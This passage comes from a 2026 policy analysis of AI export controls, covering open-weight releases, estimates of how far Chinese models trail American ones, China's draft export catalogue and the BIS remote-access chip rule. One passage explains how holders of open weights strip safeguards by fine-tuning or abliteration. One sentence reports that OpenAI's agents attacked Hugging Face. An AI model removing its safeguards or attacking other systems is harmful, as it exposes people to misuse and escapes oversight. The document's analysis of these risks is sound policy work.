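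But the researchers limited each task to 96 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which costs $192 at their assumed rate. A leading developer uses thousands of chips for months. An agent that succeeded at every task in this benchmark would save a foreign laboratory a lot of engineering work, but it would not provide the chips or the data.

Limits on API access would also take away only part of this help, because the best agent overall used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A foreign engineer cut off from American models would lose only whatever advantage the strongest closed models have over DeepSeek's model, and the benchmark did not measure that advantage.

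### What restricting publication would cost

If publication shortens the delay that restrictions create, a government might want to restrict publication too. Cottier gives this idea some support. He thinks it is good on the whole for the top laboratories to publish less about their language models, and he recommends that they discuss the risks with one another before disclosing important ideas. He estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for about nine. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, though he did not calculate by how much.

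A delay of this kind does much less harm than a ban, because other researchers can eventually check the work. They can check very little of what companies keep secret. In the transparency index, 12 of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, by contrast, includes a safety evaluation that rated R1's built-in safeguards as only moderate, and peer review probably encouraged DeepSeek to disclose this.

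Secrecy also slows research into how models go wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning and safety, could not include the same analyses of o1 because OpenAI hides that model's reasoning. The researchers therefore could not tell whether their findings applied to reasoning models in general or only to R1. They also struggled to explain some of R1's behavior because DeepSeek had not disclosed its exact training data. A ban on publishing methods would create the same difficulties for safety researchers everywhere, including in the country that imposed it.

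Much of the harm from restricting publication would fall on American researchers. A well-funded Chinese laboratory could work out many unpublished ideas for itself, as DeepSeek did after o1, but an American university group often could not. Restrictions can also drive away foreign researchers, and Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* points out that global talent helped build the American lead.

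American researchers also learn from Chinese papers, as the many projects based on R1 show, and Beijing could cut off access to those papers. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, does not think Beijing is shutting off its open models now, but sees China's proposed export controls as a reminder that it can. American limits on publication would make it easier for Chinese officials to justify their own.

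## Releasing model weights openly

Publishing a model's weights lets people use the model without having to build it themselves, as they would if they had only a paper describing it. Critics of API restrictions rely heavily on the argument that cutting foreigners off from an American model achieves little if they can download an equally good one for free. Recent estimates put the best open models roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed requiring export licenses for the strongest of them.

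### What a download gives the user

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, evaluated Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. They did not need an account with Z.ai, and the company could not see their questions or end their access.

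A criminal or a foreign army can also run an openly released model. Z.ai used the MIT license, which permits almost any use. The main obstacle is hardware, because a leading open model can need millions of dollars' worth to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). A user without that much money can rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model.

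Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. Abliteration does this more directly by finding the internal pattern associated with refusal and deleting it from the weights. Someone running a downloaded model also avoids the classifiers and account monitoring that protect a closed one. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with cleverly worded prompts, so it treated the results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

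Developers cannot undo a release. Z.ai could take down its own download page, but that would not affect existing copies. It could publish a safer version of GLM-5.2 but could not make anyone switch to it.

### The arguments over release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) finds that open models benefit innovation, competition and transparency, and let more people decide how AI behaves. For example, a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a researcher can study the model's internal workings.

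The June order strengthened the commercial argument for open models. According to The National Law Review, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that month that if Washington could switch off access overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would suffer. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used open-weight models to fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

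The main argument against release is that attackers can use the model as freely as anyone else. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The report does not show whether the hackers would have failed without DeepSeek, the question Kapoor and colleagues wanted studies of open models to answer.

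### Marginal risk

For open models, the added-risk comparison is usually called marginal risk, and the baseline is closed models or older technology such as a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating it in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes:

1. Specify the threat, including who would use the model and for what.
2. Assess how serious the threat would be without open models.
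3. Assess the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much releasing the weights adds to the threat.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose the threat is that criminals will use the open model GLM-5.2 to attack people whose web browsers are out of date. Without open models, the criminals could try a closed one such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but Anthropic might block their requests. Existing defenses include automatic browser updates.

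CAISI's tests provide some evidence for the fourth step. CAISI gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, along with the patches that fixed them, and scored how powerful an attack the model could build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 38%. In a separate check on ten of these tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused to help. Criminals therefore get a tool that is weaker than Opus 4.8 but did not refuse in that check. The tests cannot show how many more attacks would succeed as a result, so the estimate remains uncertain even for a danger that is fairly easy to measure.

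In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that researchers who seemed to disagree had often studied different steps in assessing that risk. They found low marginal risk in some cases and a lack of evidence in others, so their work does not show that open models are safe, although it is sometimes read that way.

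Advocates of restriction reply that the added risk will grow as models improve. A model that gives vague advice about hacking offers an attacker little more than a search engine does, but one that can break into a company's systems without supervision offers far more. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, which releases open models, expressed a similar worry in November 2026, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm."

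Officials can hide growing danger by comparing each new open model only with the last one. Every release then looks like a small step, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem in the second step of their framework by comparing with a world that has no open models. But that comparison measures the effect of openness in general. An official deciding whether to block one American release also has to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a similar Chinese model is already out.

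### What US officials have recommended

The main official study of open model weights dates from July 2024, when the best open models were much weaker than they are now. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote it at the request of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA considered restricting the release of powerful models' weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and simply promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restriction "at this time."

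Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult," even if the abilities of future models were known. The agency's report also recommends continuing to collect evidence in case restrictions become necessary, which people who cite it as an endorsement of open release usually leave out.

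The Trump administration went further in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which left release decisions to developers but directed the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The administration argued that open models help startups and researchers, and that American ones could become global standards. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and track their adoption, and CAISI presented its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a response. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

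Official policy has therefore encouraged American open models while treating Chinese ones as a security concern. The June 2026 order did not change this, because both models were closed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model could first do what the best open model can do now. Using an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two estimates differ partly because American companies such as Meta had made some of the best open models in that period.

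CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that it tested in April, about eight months behind the American leaders. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

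DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, so that test could not separate them. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. CAISI does not publish PortBench, so developers cannot have trained on its tasks. DeepSeek chose which results to report. CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI, but it committed to its tests in advance, which limited its ability to favor American models.

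In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the same cyber ability as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber ability, using short tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

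| Estimate | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models | Index of dozens of benchmarks | About 3 months on average |
| DeepSeek's own results, April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Software, science, mathematics and cyber | About 6 months |
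| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models | Its own cyber tasks and networks | 4 to 7 months |

An average can hide a larger gap on a particular skill. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points on the browser test, while GLM-5.2 earned 21%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The Decoder reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed a full exploit on that test, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 was still dangerous to poorly defended targets. It finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

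### How long an API restriction can matter

These figures give a rough estimate of how long restricting a leading closed model can keep its abilities from people who would otherwise have used it. A restriction imposed on the day of release and enforced perfectly would work until someone published an equally good open model. That would probably take six to eight months for general abilities (perhaps three on Epoch AI's average) and four to seven months for cyber abilities. The order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release and lasted 18 days, about a seventh of the shortest cyber estimate.

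Unlike a single order, a standing policy of restricting every new leading model on release would keep foreign users a constant few months behind. Whether that is worth the lost sales depends on what happens during those months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. This suggests that even a few months are valuable if software companies use them to fix flaws.

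The real delay could easily be shorter, because a blocked customer can turn to a competitor's closed model, buy access from a reseller or use a developer's unreleased model. It may be shorter still for criminals, because CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. A somewhat weaker open model that never refuses may therefore already be the better tool for an attack.

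The delay could also be longer than estimated. Chinese developers had access to American models while they built the ones that CAISI and AISI tested. If distilling the American models helped them keep up, effective limits on API access would widen the gap.

### Who uses open models

The best-known example of an adversary using an American open model is ChatBIT. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to create it. The American Action Forum describes it as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence to support military decisions. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban in China.

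This clearly shows that adversaries use freely available models, but it is weak evidence that Llama gave them something they lacked. The researchers used a small, outdated model, and Chinese companies were already releasing their own. Openly released models now spread mainly from China to other countries. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to their choice of model. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and were the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by almost 1,000% since January 2025.

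OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its customers tend to compare prices, so 61% is not China's share of the world market. Download counts include repeat downloads by the same user. The figures are better evidence of Chinese models' popularity among software developers than of their share of AI use worldwide.

Some governments have adopted Chinese models without advertising it. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model in March 2026 with support from a government program, and the model's configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. So does K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates.

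### American proposals to limit Chinese models

By September 2026, policymakers in Washington had been debating for months whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. Some proposals date from 2025. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced that January would have prohibited importing AI technology from China. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would bar federal agencies from using AI made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions.

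A ban on use in federal agencies is much easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government controls its own computers. Anyone else can copy an open model from a server in a third country. A ban on private use could also face a First Amendment challenge, though it is uncertain how courts would treat weights.

Neither type of ban would make American export controls more effective, because neither would reduce what foreign users can get. The bans would be meant to protect Americans from hidden flaws, censored answers or dependence on a Chinese supplier. Export law already creates one risk for American companies that use Chinese models, since an engineer who sends controlled technical data to a Chinese company's API is exporting it. Running the downloaded model on a company computer in the United States does not send the data anywhere.

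### China's list of restricted exports

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology publish the country's version of the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. It dates from 2001, and officials revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, officials added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say over any sale.

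Beijing could also stop technology from leaving by reversing foreign acquisitions, even of companies that had already moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry examined the deal, and a security review led by China's main planning agency forced the companies to reverse it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

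In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported. On October 16 the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data. It would require licenses for the weights, source code and certain other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

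- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same threshold as in the American rule of January 2025.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggests that the license requirement might depend partly on whether the developer trained the model on "important data," a broad legal category of information related to national security or the economy.

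ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 training operations by October 20, 2026. The largest had used about a fifth as many. The size threshold of two trillion weights would affect more models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, so training operations understate their ability. But a developer could easily avoid the size threshold by building a model just under it.

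Like the American rule, the Chinese draft would leave API access alone and exempt material that is already public. But the American rule never required a license to publish weights, while the draft could require one the first time a company posts a covered model. China's Commerce Ministry says it would license open-source exports automatically once companies register them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear how this would work in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

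The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15, but they required companies to start registering exports of the 40 technologies immediately. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. The registration rule also covers deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control, like the Manus sale. Even if officials never refuse an open release, they would learn about each one beforehand through registration.

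### Whether Beijing will limit open release

President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, and some observers took this as a promise that China would keep releasing its best models. Webster disagrees because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

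Beijing gains a lot from the present policy. Open models put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products and may bring business to Chinese cloud providers. They also let developers with few chips reach foreign users who supply their own. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to end the policy, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organize online in China. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead it to do so.

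Developers have already become more cautious. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models before release. Beijing's draft, which would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, probably influenced these decisions, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model for paying customers.

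If more Chinese developers followed Alibaba, the best open models would fall further behind the best closed ones, and an American API restriction would matter for longer in countries like India and Brazil. It would make much less difference to the Chinese military, the target that most concerns American officials, because Beijing can give its forces models that it does not let companies publish.

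## Limits on rented computing power

Chinese laboratories need advanced chips to train strong open models, and American law keeps them from buying those chips freely. Until November 2026, however, they could apparently rent the same chips in data centers outside China. A new rule requires a license to send chips to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. Its supporters are trying to control computing power because it is the only input to AI that open publication cannot spread.

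### Why computing power is easier to control

A chip can work for only one laboratory at a time and can't be downloaded, whereas a thousand laboratories can use an online paper at once at almost no cost. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that officials can detect large collections of chips, count them, and keep particular users from getting them, which is much harder with data or algorithms. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

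The history of GPT-3 supports this argument, since other developers had its paper but mostly lacked the computing power to copy it.

Chip controls affect only future models, since a company keeps the weights it has already trained and needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. A fixed limit also weakens over time as training methods improve. Renting is harder to control because the chips never cross a border where customs officers could check them.

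### From the 2022 chip controls to the H200 terms

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a year later it tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The tighter limits ended legal sales of the H800, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers as a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. Chinese-headquartered companies have also needed licenses for chips delivered to them outside China since November 17, 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and two more foreign direct product rules, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, would have extended chip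 licensing worldwide.

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed one of these controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has better memory. The new policy also covers similar and weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States. The seller has to certify that:

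- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders
- production for China will not use up factory capacity needed for American customers
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips, or a sample of each batch, before they leave the country

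The seller must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The conditions BIS summarized in the rule's preamble cover the chips and their users, but not the weights of models trained on the chips. Under those conditions, a Chinese company that got a license could train a model on H200s and publish it.

The volume limit could allow very large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, and at full speed those chips could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. BIS could still refuse the licenses, and Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not allowed into the country.

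Under the January terms, a Chinese company seeking H200s in Shenzhen got a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the controls, since Washington has more influence over a data center in Singapore than over one in Shenzhen.

### What the November rule requires

The new rule responds to a shift in the chip trade. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after Washington tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of the new data centers there sold computing power to Chinese companies, and some chips were probably smuggled into China.

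BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created section 744.24 of the EAR, which applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. For example, an American company would ordinarily need no license to sell servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H100s to a data center in Osaka. It now needs one if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP," the combined performance of all the chips they use. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places also count, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a Tokyo subsidiary.

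An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. If Chinese customers will use all 1,000 chips, the total is 15.8 million and the seller needs a license. If they will use 400, the total is 6.3 million and the seller doesn't need one. But if Chinese customers use another 400 at the operator's second data center in Tokyo, and the two sites share work as a single system, BIS combines the totals and gets 12.7 million. Sites linked only by a digital network can count as one system.

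The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if the seller has reason to know that a French customer of the Osaka data center is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. A foreign data center that runs an American developer's model for Chinese customers through an API might therefore count toward the threshold, although the rule does not treat use of the model as an export.

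The seller has to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. If the Osaka data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive and goes over the threshold, its operator needs a license, even if the operator is American. BIS will review license applications case by case.

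#### Recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply if the data center provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems," the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. A shopping app's operator can therefore keep renting chips to rank its products, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, a system that generates new content does not qualify.

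BIS reasoned that recommendation systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommendation system and train a language model on the same day. The data center would have to monitor its customers' work to be sure they used the chips only for recommendations, and the customers may not want that.

#### The five added countries

Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft, for example, could receive chips for a data center in Malaysia without this license, but a Malaysian company could not. Microsoft would still need a license under section 744.24 if it planned to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million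 TPP there.

BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also counts the United Arab Emirates as newly restricted, with an exception for preapproved companies.

#### Effective date and first reactions

BIS announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The 90-day delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* applies only to data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They have until about February 17 to get a license.

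John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Law firms mostly warned clients about the customer checks. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Katten told clients in allied countries that the rule does not ban American chips but could affect their existing customers.

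The administration may have been divided over whether to issue the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Agencies rarely disclaim their own regulations this way, and WilmerHale sees it as a sign of internal disagreement.

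### The threshold in numbers

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A data center can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to its Chinese customers without passing 12 million TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice that much computing power a year without a license.

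At 16 bits, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17. The time needed for the 10^26 training operations that the Diffusion Rule used as its threshold for weights would be:

10^26 ÷ (7.5×10^17) ≈ 1.33×10^8 seconds, or about 4.2 years

Using 8-bit numbers would double the chips' top speed and halve this time, but real training runs never reach top speed. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.3×10^24 operations. DeepSeek therefore got about a third of the chips' top 16-bit speed.

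| Training run | Operations | 757 H100s at top 16-bit speed | At DeepSeek's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold | 10^26 | 4.2 years | about 12 years |
| The largest known Chinese run as of October 2026 | about 2×10^25 | 10 months | about 2.4 years |
| DeepSeek V3 | about 3.3×10^24 | 7 weeks | about 5 months |

A laboratory that depended on one cluster this size could not build a leading model from scratch, because training would take 12 years. It could train another V3, the base model for R1, in five months.

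Distillation needs much less computing power. At DeepSeek's speed, a laboratory with a finished model of V3's size could train it on all the answers that Anthropic says Alibaba collected, an estimated 150 billion tokens, in about a day and a half. It would probably need several attempts and more training afterwards. Even so, the limit does little to stop a laboratory that already has a good base model from copying another model's skills.

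The cluster could also run open models for a great many people. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that V3 and R1 generated 168 billion tokens in one day, running on an average of about 1,800 H800s. At the same rate, 757 chips would generate about 70 billion tokens a day, enough for 70 million answers of 1,000 tokens. BIS said it set the limit at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, but a military intelligence unit could do a lot with far fewer than 757 chips.

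The limit applies to each data center or linked group of data centers, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one model across them, because BIS would count linked sites together. But it could use each site separately for experiments or to answer customers' requests.

Another restriction could apply to smaller rentals. BIS says a 2023 control already requires a license for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company remotely uses more than 50% of a data center's computing power. On this reading, a 500-chip data center built entirely for one Chinese customer would need a license even though it is below the 12 million limit. Nvidia told data center operators in early November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

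Chinese customers can also rent chips inside the United States. According to National Law Review, section 744.24 does not cover those chips because they have not been exported. American officials can at least get records from a data center in Virginia more easily than from one in Johor.

### Whether limits have slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.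 He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.

DeepSeek's admission of a flaw in its own model is some evidence of a shortage, because companies seldom admit such flaws without reason, although executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or excuse a weak product. Estimates of training runs also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train. Twenty months later, the largest known Chinese run was about a fifth of that size.

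China's own chips have not yet filled the gap. The *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training. BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own bureau's controls, and Huawei has had more than a year since to expand production.

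#### The argument that controls helped China

Critics reply that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The H800's slow connections made it hard to spread one model over many chips, and DeepSeek designed V3 and its training software to reduce that problem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. Huang had an interest in opposing the controls because they were costing Nvidia sales, but Chinese companies plausibly do buy more domestic chips when they can't count on American ones.

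V3 is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls, so its success reflects the gap in those controls more than the effect of the tighter limits that followed. DeepSeek also published its methods, which lets American laboratories use them on far more chips. Greater efficiency helps a laboratory with few chips compete, but having more chips is still an advantage.

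Chinese open models are only about three to eight months behind the best American ones, even though their largest known training runs are several times smaller. So the controls seem to have reduced the scale of Chinese training much more than the ability of Chinese models. Distillation and better methods may each explain part of the difference.

Most of this evidence comes from a period when Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, so it probably understates what a well-enforced limit would do. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips they rented. The new rule had been in force for only a few weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to affect any published model. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind in 2027, the case for controlling computing power will be stronger, although an assessment would also have to account for the gaps between those laboratories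 and any new limits on distillation.

### The dispute over Commerce's authority

ECRA authorizes Commerce to control exports, reexports and transfers of items. In its cloud opinions, BIS had treated renting out computing power as outside its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

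BIS has its strongest case when a company exports chips. Commerce has long required licenses for exports that the seller knows are intended for a prohibited use, such as a missile program, and section 744.24 makes serving too many Chinese customers a prohibited use. BIS can argue that it is controlling the chips, not the rental service. This is consistent with its earlier advice, which concerned the service provider, not the company selling the hardware.

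The argument is weaker for a data center that changes its customers after the chips arrive. BIS calls this a "transfer (in-country)," and the regulations already define that term to include a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country. But an operator could answer that renting the same chips to a different customer is a data center's ordinary business and does not transfer anything.

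BIS has the least legal support for its demand that existing providers get a license within 90 days. These providers may have bought their chips legally and may be serving the same customers as before, in which case there is no new export and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS warned only that providers without a license would "face future export restrictions," which it could impose by refusing to let them buy more chips. That threat may be enough to make a company comply if it needs Nvidia's next product.

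The bureau's claim about the 2023 control is also open to challenge. It says the words "for an entity" in that control always covered a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data center, and it advises companies to report their own violations. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's claims about past deployments as "contestable." A company facing a penalty could argue that it had no fair warning, since the bureau's earlier advice treated such rentals as outside its rules.

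According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows the earlier advice without overturning it. The rule therefore does little to help Commerce defend the June order against Anthropic. Officials took care to tie the rule to physical chips, which suggests they knew a control on the service alone would be harder to justify.
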